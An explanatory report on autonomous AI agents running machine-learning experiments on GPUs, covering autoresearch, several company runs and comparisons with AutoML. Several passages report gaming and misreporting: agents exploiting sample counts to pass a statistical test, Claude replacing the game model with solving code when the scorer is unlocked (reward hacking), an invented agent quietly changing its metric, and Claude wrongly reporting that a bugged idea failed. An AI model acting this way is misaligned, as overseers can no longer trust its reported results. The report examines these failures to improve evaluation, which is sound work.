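# Autonomous AI research agents with GPU access: what practitioners report and how far the claims can be checked

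## What is an autonomous research agent, and what does it do with a GPU?

An autonomous research agent is a language model that runs experiments with little or no help. It proposes a change to some software, writes the code, starts the run, reads the result and decides what to try next. Since early 2026, engineers, university groups and AI companies have given such agents graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which people train neural networks, and left them to work for anything from a night to ten weeks. The research is usually about machine learning itself. The agents train small models and try to improve them or speed up their training.

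A language model only produces text, so it needs a program around it to turn that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's instructions to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This sometimes happens hundreds of times before the model sends a final message. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the word "harness" only for this loop, and calls the log of events the "session" and the place where code runs the "sandbox". Researchers often use "harness" more broadly, for all the software, instructions and rules around the model.

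### Training a small language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It computes these probabilities using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. At each training step, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how poorly it predicted the tokens that followed, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. A small model needs a few thousand of these steps.

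The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. Validation loss is the same average on text that the model did not see in training. The text must be unseen because a model can memorise its training data. *Parameter Golf*, an account of a contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026, reports that a faulty data script put 40,000 of the 50,000 validation documents into the training set. Several entries then received implausibly good scores, most of them from people who had copied the script without knowing it was faulty.

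Many agent experiments use another contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which people race to train a small GPT model with 124 million weights to a validation loss of 3.28. This loss, measured in natural logarithms, means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.28 ≈ 27). The evaluation group METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

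Loss per token becomes misleading when an experiment changes the model's vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total cost by the length of the text:

bits per byte = (sum of −log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

A loss of 3.28 equals 4.73 bits per token, or 1.05 bits per byte if a token averages 4.5 bytes. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8. In OpenAI's contest, where a model had to fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight GPUs, the best score fell from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte in six weeks. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a widely copied template for overnight agent runs, also uses bits per byte. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes the same underlying quantity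 as a common measure for the largest models.

A researcher who wants a lower loss can change the architecture, the optimizer or the hyperparameters. The architecture is the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. One successful entry in OpenAI's contest ran three of its eleven layers three times each, which gave 17 processing steps without adding any weights. The optimizer is the rule that updates the weights after each batch. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

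By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. For the speedrun model, that is roughly 740 million operations per token, and a run processes hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU because it splits into pieces that can run side by side. *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, attached to fast memory. The H100, a common Nvidia model, has 132 cores. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on the GPU. Cores often sit idle waiting for data from memory, so a kernel that moves less data can be much faster than another that computes the same result.

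Finally, the same recipe gives a slightly different loss each time it is run. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. The variation in loss between seeds is called seed noise. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, ran 18 models as agents on the speedrun and accepted a record only if eight training runs averaged a loss below 3.27859, rather than the target of 3.28. A recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so a gain of 0.001 in one run is very weak evidence of an improvement. The loss also varies a little between runs with the same seed, because GPUs do not compute in exactly the same way each time.

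### One experiment, step by step

The clearest description of the working cycle comes from Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. They had one agent design an image-recognition network over about ten weeks. Each experiment went as follows:

1. The agent reads its instructions and the research log, which holds every earlier attempt and its outcome.
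2. It proposes one change and writes down why the change might help. It must cite earlier work or declare the idea its own extrapolation.
3. It edits the code or the settings, and checks that the new network stays within the limits on size and computation.
4. It enters the plan in the log, submits the job to the cluster's scheduler (the program that shares out machines among users) and ends its turn.
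5. When the job finishes, a small script prompts the agent again. The agent finds the score in the training output.
6. It adds the score to the log, with the difference from the best result so far and a short interpretation.
7. If the score is a new best, the agent saves the change in version control and builds on it from then on. Otherwise it restores the previous code. Then it starts again.

The agent submitted about 150 jobs in this way and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The median run took two and a half hours and the longest about six days. The agent was idle for most of those ten weeks, because queueing and training took up roughly 90% of the time.

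Other systems handle the waiting differently. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026), an ordinary script checks every 15 minutes that the training process is still running and the GPU is busy, and calls the model only when training ends. Zhang estimates that querying the model every five minutes during an eight-hour run would take 96 calls and cost about $0.50. The agent must also try two training steps before any full run. This dry run stopped 18% of planned experiments, often because of mismatched array sizes or missing imports. In *Athanor* (2026), several agents send jobs to a shared service instead of waiting for them to finish. The service runs each job when a GPU is free and writes the result to a record that all the agents can read.

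An agent that follows the keep-or-restore rule in the last step never accepts a temporary loss for a later gain, so its search is greedy and moves from one small improvement to the next. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for cautious proposals to this rule and less of it to the model, though they base this on a single run.

### What the harness supplies

Much of a harness consists of plain text files. For its May 2026 speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) lists separate files for the rules, the goal, the current plan and a running log, from which a fresh agent could pick up the work. The instructions can be very detailed. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a system for building medical models, they direct the agent to read the error output after a crash and attempt a fix, kill any run that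 goes more than ten minutes over its time budget, keep simpler code when performance is equal, and never pause to ask a human whether to continue.

The agent needs a log because its context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, and a long run produces far more. Codex handles the overflow by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version. Zhang caps the agent's whole memory at about 5,000 characters, split between a project brief that the agent cannot edit and a rolling list of results and decisions. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to read the full log at the start of each session. When the log outgrew what the model could attend to, the agent also had to write a digest of its findings and read that along with the log. Mishra-Sharma (2026) warns in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* that later sessions run into the same dead ends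 if the log leaves out failed attempts.

Agents differ in their access to literature. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had none at first but could later search papers, code repositories and a library of models. Prime Intellect gave agents no internet access in its larger comparison of 18 models, partly because agents in its earlier experiments had relied on other people's published entries.

Starting an agent on a cluster takes only a few lines of code. In a blog post, Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, gives a script that requests one H100 for 48 hours and opens a terminal session that keeps running after the user disconnects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs inside that session. The user types an instruction such as "Read CHANGELOG.md and pick up the next task", disconnects, and checks on it from time to time. Mishra-Sharma used this set-up with Claude Opus 4.6 to write a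 cosmology program, but the set-up isn't specific to cosmology. Because the model sometimes stopped before the task was complete, the post also recommends a loop that prompts it to continue, up to 20 times in the example, until it reports that the goal is met. An earlier version of the post, Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), also describes a steering file that collaborators can edit to redirect the agent during a run.

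*Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that a harness built for research can make an agent more reliable, but also makes it hard to tell how much of a result came from the harness and how much from the model.

### Three kinds of work

In replication, the agent receives a published paper or a description of a method and has to rebuild the code and obtain the reported result. A grader can then compare the agent's result with the reported one. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce past speedrun records and found that the models of the time struggled even with detailed hints. They regard replication as necessary for a research agent but not enough to make it a researcher.

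A new kernel must compute the right output and do so faster than the old one. A single measurement can take only seconds, so an agent can try many versions in a day. The correctness test is the weak point because it covers only the inputs that someone thought to include.

Training and architecture experiments have no known answer. The agent looks for a lower loss, or for the same loss in less time, and random variation between seeds makes every comparison less certain. Projects differ widely in what they let the agent change. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent rewrote the network itself. In its May experiments, Prime Intellect fixed the model, the data and the architecture, and let the agents change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings such as the learning-rate schedule. People dispute whether this more restricted work differs from AutoML, the older software that searches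 for good settings automatically.

### Five questions about autonomy

People call all of these runs autonomous, but the word can mean that the agent did any of at least five things: choose the problem, choose the metric, decide on each experiment, repair failures, or judge the result. Two well-documented projects differ in which of these the agent did.

| Question | Safdar and Saadeldin | Prime Intellect, 18 models |
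|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | The researchers | The company |
| Who chose the metric? | The researchers: accuracy on held-out images | The company: fewest steps to a loss of 3.28 |
| Who decided on each experiment? | The agent | The agent |
| Who repaired failures? | Mostly the researchers | The agent; the harness repeated the launch prompt when it got stuck |
| Who judged the result? | The agent, by a fixed rule | A script that the agent could not edit |

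The short answers leave out some human influence. Before the last phase of their project, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent a list of five possible directions, and it later tried a version of each. They report this as an intervention. At Prime Intellect, no person chose individual experiments, but staff did choose which runs to continue. They launched at least three runs for most models, and after 24 hours they continued the best one if it looked promising.

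Repairs are just as easy to overlook. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent twice tried to start training on the cluster's shared login machine, and it sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones. In each case, a small wrapper program fixed the problem and became part of the harness. The agent did fix one crash in its own code without help.

The last question matters most in deciding whether to believe a result. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) insists on "evaluator-owned" outcomes, meaning scores produced by a program the agent can't control. Prime Intellect adopted its locked script after agents in earlier runs had exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that coding agents made experiments cheaper for contestants but made attribution and scoring harder for the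 organisers.

The answers can differ within a single project, as in this invented case. On Friday, an engineer tells an agent to lower a small model's validation loss by Monday. The full validation set is slow to process, so the agent switches to a sample of 200 documents. It picks and runs 90 experiments. On Saturday night the disk fills up, and the engineer logs in, deletes old files and restarts the job. On Monday the agent reports a 2% improvement on its sample, and the engineer passes the figure on.

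The engineer chose this problem and repaired the failure, while the agent changed the metric, decided on every experiment and judged the outcome. A report of the weekend could truthfully say that the agent designed and ran all 90 experiments by itself, but nobody would know whether the model had improved on the full validation set. If the engineer had stopped the agent from editing the scoring script and rerun the winning recipe on several seeds, the run would have been less autonomous, but the 2% gain would have been much easier to believe.

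## What have practitioners reported from experiments left running overnight?

Most of the overnight runs publicly described since March 2026 use autoresearch or a modified copy of it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch that month under an open licence. Several companies then ran almost the same experiment on their own machines and published the numbers, so readers can compare them at least roughly. Others gave their agents different tasks, with more mixed results.

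### How autoresearch works

The setup has three files. The first, `prepare.py`, downloads the data, builds the vocabulary and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop in about 630 lines, according to Garry's List, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, `program.md`, contains the agent's instructions in plain English, which the human edits. Karpathy also tells users to switch off the coding agent's permission checks, because an agent that has to ask before each command can't work through the night.

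Every training run lasts five minutes, not counting start-up, and ends with a score in bits per byte on held-out text. The agent then applies the same keep-or-restore rule as Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. One GPU runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

Every run gets the same five minutes, so the agent can compare a large model directly with a small one. A change can win because the model learns more from each training step, or because the steps are faster and more of them fit into the run. The winning recipe may not be the best one for a longer run, such as five hours.

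Scores from different machines are not comparable, as Karpathy warns. Red Hat, which sells software for running programs on clusters, tried the unmodified script on two Nvidia chips. In five minutes, the H100 completed 943 steps and scored 0.9951, while the older A100 completed 384 steps and scored 1.1044. The difference of 0.109 is almost five times the total improvement Red Hat's agent later made on the H100.

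The first results chart in the repository covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. One early change halved the batch size, so the model took more training steps in the time available. Others lengthened the "warmdown", the last part of training, in which the learning rate falls towards zero, or shortened the span of earlier text available to some layers. The last improvement on the chart came only from a different random seed. In a later session, neither that seed nor another kept change, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training, helped again. The keep-or-restore rule accepts all lower scores, including those due to chance.

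### From a small model to a larger one

The result that made autoresearch famous came from a longer run. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy left an agent working for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The agent worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied the roughly 20 changes together to a 24-layer model, which trained 11% faster.

"Faster" here means a shorter training time on the leaderboard for *nanochat*, Karpathy's small codebase for training chat models. The leaderboard records how long eight H100s take to train a model that beats GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on CORE, an average over 22 tests. GPT-2's score is 0.2565. The agent's changes cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

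Karpathy's own account of this record, in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, gives good reasons to believe the gain. CORE scores vary a lot between identical runs. Seven runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.2512 and 0.2677, and three of them fell short of GPT-2. Karpathy ran the new recipe five times, and its average of 0.2690 was higher than the best of those seven. The new recipe also had a slightly lower validation loss, 0.71808 against 0.71854, although it trained on about 8% less text for each weight in the model. Cutting the text accounts for most of the 11%, and the rest, around 3%, must come from faster processing.

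Anyone with eight H100s can retrain the winning recipe, since the code is public, but outsiders can't repeat the two-day search that produced it. Karpathy used a private version of autoresearch, and the leaderboard entry does not name the agent's model or its hardware, or give the number of crashed runs. Karpathy himself decided how far to shorten the training, setting the amount of text by hand and judging that a further small cut wasn't worth pursuing.

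People made the three earlier improvements on the same leaderboard. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic saved about 4% of the time, doubling the batch size saved 5%, and a new training dataset saved 27%. The agent's 20 changes together saved more time than either of the first two improvements, but much less than the third. The public version of autoresearch could not have found the third, because the data are in the file that the agent is not allowed to edit.

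Karpathy expects large AI companies to have many agents tune small models, with people or other agents moving the best ideas up to larger ones. The 24-layer test supports one step of that plan, from one model size to a larger one, but both sizes are tiny by those companies' standards. Critics immediately objected that the agent had mostly done what AutoML software does.

### Sixteen GPUs or one

An agent with one GPU spends most of its time waiting. The SkyPilot team, which makes an open-source tool for starting jobs on many clouds and clusters, published a test of an agent with 16. They gave Claude Code Karpathy's files and instructions for using SkyPilot. The agent ended up with 13 H100s and three of the newer H200s. Over eight hours it submitted about 910 experiments. About 700 gave a valid result, and the others crashed or were still in the queue at the end. The score fell from 1.003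 to 0.974 bits per byte, an improvement of 2.9%.

With many GPUs, the agent ran experiments in waves of 10 to 13 instead of trying one change at a time and deciding what to do next after each. With 12 runs, it could test three values of one setting against four values of another and see whether the two settings affected each other. It tried six model widths in one wave, saw that wider models did better, and settled on one twice as wide as the original. An even wider model was too slow to train properly in five minutes.

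SkyPilot's test did not include a single-GPU agent, so its argument that such an agent might have tried one slightly wider model, seen no improvement and moved on is plausible but untested. The post's comparison of eight hours with 72 comes from a simulation, and 72 hours is roughly what 700 experiments take at ten an hour. A single-GPU agent might have skipped many of those experiments, since it would have seen each result before choosing the next. It could also have planned the same grid of 12 runs and carried them out one after another. Even on SkyPilot's figures, the parallel search saved time but used 128 GPU-hours, where the sequential one would have used 72.

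The search had clear diminishing returns:

| Stage of SkyPilot's run | Experiments | Bits per byte | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings | first 200 | 1.003 to 0.981 | 0.022 |
| Model width | 200 to 420 | 0.981 to 0.977 | 0.004 |
| Retuning the wider model | 420 to 560 | 0.977 to 0.975 | 0.002 |
| Optimizer | 560 to 700 | 0.975 to 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Combinations of settings | 700 to 910 | about 0.974 | under 0.0001 per experiment |

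Three quarters of the total gain came from the first 200 experiments, before the agent had found the wider model. The post presents that model as the main discovery and credits it with a larger gain than any single setting, which may be true when changes are compared one at a time.

The mixed hardware makes the results of the later stages hard to interpret. After a few waves the agent noticed, without being told, that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on the H200s, which fit more steps into five minutes. From then on it screened ideas on the H100s and reran the best two or three on the H200s. The ranking sometimes changed. For example, one learning-rate setting that could win on an H100 always lost on an H200. The gains after the first stage total only 0.007, so if the early scores came from H100s and the final ones from H200s, the faster chip would explain most of the improvement.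 SkyPilot names the chip only for the 0.975 score, which came from an H200.

Red Hat's run was close to the original design, with one H100 and Claude Code using Anthropic's Opus model. Roy Belio, who wrote the report, packaged autoresearch for Red Hat's platform and left it running for about 24 hours. The agent ran 198 experiments and kept 29, and the score fell from 0.9951 to 0.972. Like SkyPilot's agent, it gained from smaller batches and more steps. It also widened one part of each layer rather than adding many more layers, and a late change to how the optimizer treats one group of weights brought the score down from 0.974. Some ideas failed badly, such as sharing one set of weights between the model's input and output, a common way to save memory, which raised the score to 3.2.

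Red Hat's agent reached a slightly lower score than SkyPilot's with under a third as many valid experiments and about a fifth of the GPU time. In an overnight session that Karpathy's agent posted to the repository, the score fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The three results should not be ranked because the machines differed, but all ended near 0.97, and running more experiments did not obviously help. Three teams started from nominally the same script on mostly H100s, yet their baselines ranged from 0.9951 to 1.003. That spread of 0.008 is larger than the total gain SkyPilot's agent made after its first 200 experiments.

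Unlike Karpathy, neither company tried its final recipe on a larger model, and neither reports repeat runs of it. It is therefore unclear whether gains of this size in the later part of both searches exceed noise. The first 0.02 or so of improvement is much more likely to be real, because agents in separate projects found it in similar ways.

SkyPilot puts the cost at under $300, including about $9 for Claude. It released the agent's instructions and the job files, and published the winning settings. Red Hat released its container, deployment files and results.

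### Two models on the same task

Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) describes 71 experiments on two tasks. The first was again Karpathy's training task, used here to compare two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the faster Codex-Spark. Each model had six hours on the same H100 and started from the same code.

Codex normally exits when it considers a task complete. Early users of autoresearch had found that GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever, while Claude Opus 4.6 kept going for more than 12 hours and 118 experiments. Karpathy agreed that Codex could not run the loop properly. To keep Codex running, Cerebras wrote a script that started a new session for each experiment. Each session read the instructions and the log of results, made one change, trained for five minutes and exited. A crash therefore affected only one experiment, and the context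 window never filled up.

GPT-5.4 had 67% of its proposals accepted, and Codex-Spark had 17%. Codex-Spark answered about 35 seconds faster per call and made nearly twice as many proposals, but its rejected proposals used two hours of GPU time, compared with 20 minutes for GPT-5.4's. Cerebras concludes that good proposals matter more than fast ones, even though it markets its AI chips for their speed in running models. The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of quality, because the rule accepted ties and a model can collect many acceptances by adjusting one setting in small steps. GPT-5.4 did this with the share of training spent on the warmdown, which it raised from 0.5 to 0.95.

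Both models found that a longer warmdown helped. Cerebras takes this as a sign that such searches discover real effects and not just noise. The other runs support that, since Karpathy's agent raised the same setting to 0.7 and SkyPilot's settled on 0.6. All the agents lengthened the warmdown, though by widely different amounts. They may have started with the same idea, because the benefit of a long warmdown is well known and was presumably described in the models' training data.

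### When the goal is less clear

The Decoder quotes Karpathy's doubt that progress on easily measured tasks will carry over to others: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse." Cerebras's second task shows one way this happens. The company wanted to run Kimi K2.5, a 2.5-terabyte model, on eight consumer graphics cards with a combined 192 gigabytes of memory. Models of this type contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The agents had to work out which experts to load and when, so that the model could run in 20% of its usual memory.

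After 19 major experiments, the best configuration kept 38% of the model's accuracy. By then the agents had moved on to a different question, how few experts the model needs to keep 95% of its accuracy. They tested this by switching experts off while leaving them in memory, which made the model worse without freeing any memory. The answer, about 37% of the experts, was useful, but the notes and files from this detour stayed in the project folder, where later sessions read them and went further off course. After 12 hours without supervision, the work had little to do with the original goal. The staff cleared out the old material, gave each experiment its own folder, checked results more often and steered the agents back by hand.

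Cerebras blames loose instructions and rare checks. The account fits that explanation, but the two tasks also differed in difficulty, length and how directly the score measured the goal. Nobody reran the compression task from the start with tight rules. The example does show that an agent can waste a whole night even when its measurements are correct.

Lambda's *What happens when Claude Code gets an experiment tracker* describes a task with a clear but very noisy score. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, ran the project as a live demonstration at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. For two and a half days, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make Google's Gemma 4 model better at a game similar to Tetris. It could choose among five versions of Gemma and change the prompts, how they displayed the game board, and the settings of the software that ran the model, but it did not train the model. Each experiment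 took about 30 minutes, and up to eight ran at once on H100s.

Early on, one configuration scored 7 and then, when run again, 3. An agent that kept every new best would have built on the 7 as if it were progress. According to Lambda, Claude learned to repeat each idea several times and compare the medians. The company's headline result, Gemma's rise from 0 to 16, instead uses the single best score in 468 experiments. Gemma almost certainly did improve, since it at first lost within seconds and later survived full 30-minute games, but a typical score for the final configuration would have been more informative than the peak.

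Lambda also locked the game and the scoring program with file permissions and a password. It reports that without these locks, Claude tends to discover within a few ideas that it can replace Gemma with a few lines of code that solve the game directly. This is reward hacking, and it would look like a breakthrough in a log that records only scores.

Lambda's Claude bill was about $1,200, or more than $2.50 per experiment, compared with about one cent per experiment in SkyPilot's run. Lambda used the most expensive model on its highest reasoning setting. Lambda counts the computing as free because the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, which is true for a company that owns them, but a customer would have to pay for the same hours. Lambda released the experiment-tracking software, which lets an agent query a ranked list of its earlier attempts.

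### Improving an interpretability tool

A project on sparse autoencoders came closer to ordinary research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits the internal activity of a language model into separate features, ideally ones that a person can understand. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell how well the method works. SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by using an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. One of its developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the autoencoder and left it running in a loop. Each training run took about 20 minutes on one GPU.

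Performance was measured by F1, which is 1 if the autoencoder detects every occurrence of the features and raises no false alarms. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day. That matched a simpler detector trained with the right answers, whose score the developer had regarded as a ceiling. The developer gave occasional hints during the second stage, and several of the successful ideas came from those hints or from options already in the developer's code. Claude found others by itself. The most striking was a method from a 2010 paper on a related problem. The developer had never heard of the method, and Claude adapted it to autoencoders.

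Claude was less reliable at interpreting failures. In one case, a bug stopped the new idea from running, and Claude confidently reported that the idea did not work. It corrected this only after the developer told it to check the code. It also kept returning to its first successes until the developer pushed it towards something different.

The improvements may not hold outside the benchmark. On real language models the adapted method broke at its best setting, and at weaker settings the developer could not distinguish any gain from noise. A proper test of one change would have cost more than $1,000. Two weeks earlier, another researcher's agents had reached 0.989 on the same benchmark with a different method. Two unrelated solutions matched or beat the supposed ceiling, which suggests that the benchmark had more room for improvement than its developers thought, or that agents can exploit its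 particular structure. The developer suspected that the second explanation was partly right and planned to test it on a set of varied artificial models.

### The runs side by side

The amount of evidence that outsiders can inspect varies as much as the results. The least documented account is Cerebras's secondhand report about Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, whose agent reportedly needed 37 experiments to make a small search model score 19% higher than one twice its size. Cerebras doesn't specify the test or the hardware. Prime Intellect released the most evidence, publishing the agents' notes and about 10,000 run logs from its speedrun project. The other accounts in this section fall between these two.

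| Run | Agent | Hardware and duration | Metric | Experiments | Result | Available to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, March 2026 | Not named in the leaderboard entry | Two days; final test on eight H100s | Time to match GPT-2 | About 700, of which about 680 brought no lasting gain | 2.02 to 1.80 hours | Final code and launch command; averages of five repeat runs; search code private |
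| SkyPilot, 2026 | Claude Code, version not given | 13 H100s and three H200s, 8 hours | Bits per byte after 5 minutes | About 910, of which about 210 gave no valid result | 1.003 to 0.974 | Instructions, job files, winning settings |
| Red Hat, April 2026 | Claude Code with Opus | One H100, about 24 hours | Bits per byte after 5 minutes | 198, of which 169 failed to improve the score | 0.9951 to 0.972 | Container, deployment files, results |
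| Cerebras, training, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 and Codex-Spark | One H100, 6 hours each | Bits per byte after 5 minutes | 33% and 83% of proposals rejected | Both models lengthened the warmdown | Code for the loop and the comparison |
| Cerebras, compression, March 2026 | GPT-5.4-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Codex-Spark | Eight RTX 3090s, at least 12 hours | Accuracy kept at 20% of memory | 19 major ones | 38% at best; agents left the task | Project code |
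| Lambda, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Up to eight jobs on H100s, 2.5 days | Game score | 468; number of failures not given | 0 to a peak of 16 | Experiment tracker |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | One GPU, about two days | F1 on artificial data | Number not given | 0.88 to 0.97 | Task file, final code, one sample report |

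## Do the agents design architectures or tune settings?

Most of the gains in the overnight runs came from smaller batches, longer warmdowns and wider models. AutoML software could search for such settings long before language models could write code. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that some critics therefore saw little new in autoresearch. If the critics are right, agents are an expensive way to do what AutoML already does. Agents that also design new architectures would be doing work that AutoML leaves to people.

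### How AutoML works

Hyperparameter optimisation, a branch of AutoML, starts from a list of settings and a range for each, such as a learning rate between 0.005 and 0.2. The program trains a model with one combination, records the loss and picks the next. Random search ignores the earlier results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to them to predict the loss of untried combinations, then picks one with a low predicted loss or a very uncertain prediction. TPE, a common variant, sorts past trials into good and bad ones and proposes values that are much more common among the good ones. CMA-ES draws combinations from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution as results come in.

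The other branch, neural architecture search, applies the same idea to the structure of the network. It aims to automatically find architectures that beat the ones experts design by hand (Li and Talwalkar, 2018, *What is neural architecture search?*). A person first defines a search space, for instance the operations a layer may perform and the ways layers may connect, and an algorithm then explores it. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, makes small random changes to the best networks so far and drops the worst. A conventional search can combine the options in its search space in ways nobody has tried, but it can't add new options. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) contrasts conventional search with newer methods in which a language model writes the architecture as code.

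### Karpathy's reply

Kahn quotes Karpathy as calling the older architecture search "totally useless by comparison" with a language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". In a Hacker News discussion that simonpure started in March 2026, Karpathy argued that autoresearch is not hyperparameter tuning because the agent can change any code, it doesn't need sweeps since it can try one value at a time and close in on the best, and nobody has to edit the code by hand.

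The only clear difference between the agent and AutoML is that the agent can change code, so it has no fixed list of options. Bayesian optimisation also learns from earlier results, tries values one after another and runs without help once someone has set it up. SkyPilot's agent even went back to sweeps when it had 16 GPUs.

In practice, agents may not use this freedom. Karpathy conceded in the same discussion that many of the agent's changes seemed to tune existing settings, and he described the models as "cagy" and "scared" when a problem is too open-ended. Later that month, hopechong (2026) posted SkyPilot's test to Hacker News as *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*. In that thread, Karpathy said he had briefly considered the name "autotune", and a critic argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the agent's changes much faster.

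Karpathy's best counterexample was a second round of autoresearch, which cut the time to match GPT-2 from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code behind the nanoGPT speedrun. The agent did more tuning but also wrote several architecture changes, some of which helped. One was a new skip connection, a path that carries information past some of the layers. A tuning program could not have written that code. But the agent took its inspiration from a project that people had built and that Karpathy had pointed it to.

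### The same task without an agent

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, ran the comparison the critics had asked for. They extracted 14 settings from autoresearch's training script, set a range for each by hand, and let several methods search for the lowest loss. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, split into five-minute runs, and the team repeated each search three times. The searches started from a score of about 0.991 bits per byte.

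| Method | What it could change | Best score, mean ± spread over three searches |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 together | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole training script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | The whole training script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
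| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Opus and TPE tied, since the difference between them is 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between searches, though Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus still falls short. A tie still favors TPE, which is free software and needs no language model. The classical methods also matched the Qwen agent's code-editing result in about a quarter of the time, even without counting the time Qwen took to answer.

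The agents in this test had fewer tools than a real research agent. The model had to write each proposal as a complete new script in a single reply, and it could not look anything up. The classical methods also benefited from human choices, because Karpathy had already placed the important settings at the top of the script and the team chose sensible ranges for them.

Qwen did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings. It kept trying values very close to the starting ones and barely improved on them. The same model did much better when it could edit the whole script, but the scores don't show whether its useful edits changed the architecture or only settings outside the list.

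The best result came from combining CMA-ES with the language model. CMA-ES ran the search and passed its current state to the model, which proposed the settings on 30% of the trials. In one example, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and the model rounded it to 64, which suits the hardware better. Two later systems divide the work in a similar way. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the language model chooses which parts of the autoresearch script can vary, a statistical model guides the search over them, and the language model adds new dimensions when progress stalls. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a starting network and the options around it, and a conventional algorithm searches those options. Both systems use the language model to decide what to search, a step that AutoML used to leave to people.

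### Ten weeks on one architecture

The most detailed record of one agent's work on architecture comes from a ten-week project by Safdar and Saadeldin, published in August 2026. The agent tested about 100 hypotheses. The paper describes the model only as a frontier language model and leaves its name to the supplementary material.

Safdar and Saadeldin picked a problem for which the agent could not simply copy a known recipe. A vision transformer normally cuts an image into patches and uses attention, an operation that lets each patch draw information from the others. The network also has channels, each of which records how strongly some pattern appears at every position in the image. The researchers allowed attention only between channels, though convolutions, which are small filters that slide over the image, could still pass information between neighbouring positions. Most published advice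 concerns attention between patches, so the agent's knowledge was likely to be partly wrong for this network.

The work moved from small images in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) to 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and then to the much larger ImageNet, with 1,000 classes.

| Stage | Network size | Changes accepted | Accuracy at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no literature access | up to 6 million weights | 36% | 69.67% to 95.10% |
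| CIFAR-10, with literature access | about 6 million weights | 38% | 95.10% to 96.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22 million weights | 32% | 81.34% to 83.37% |
| ImageNet | 22 to 27 million weights | 12% | 77.65% to 77.91% |

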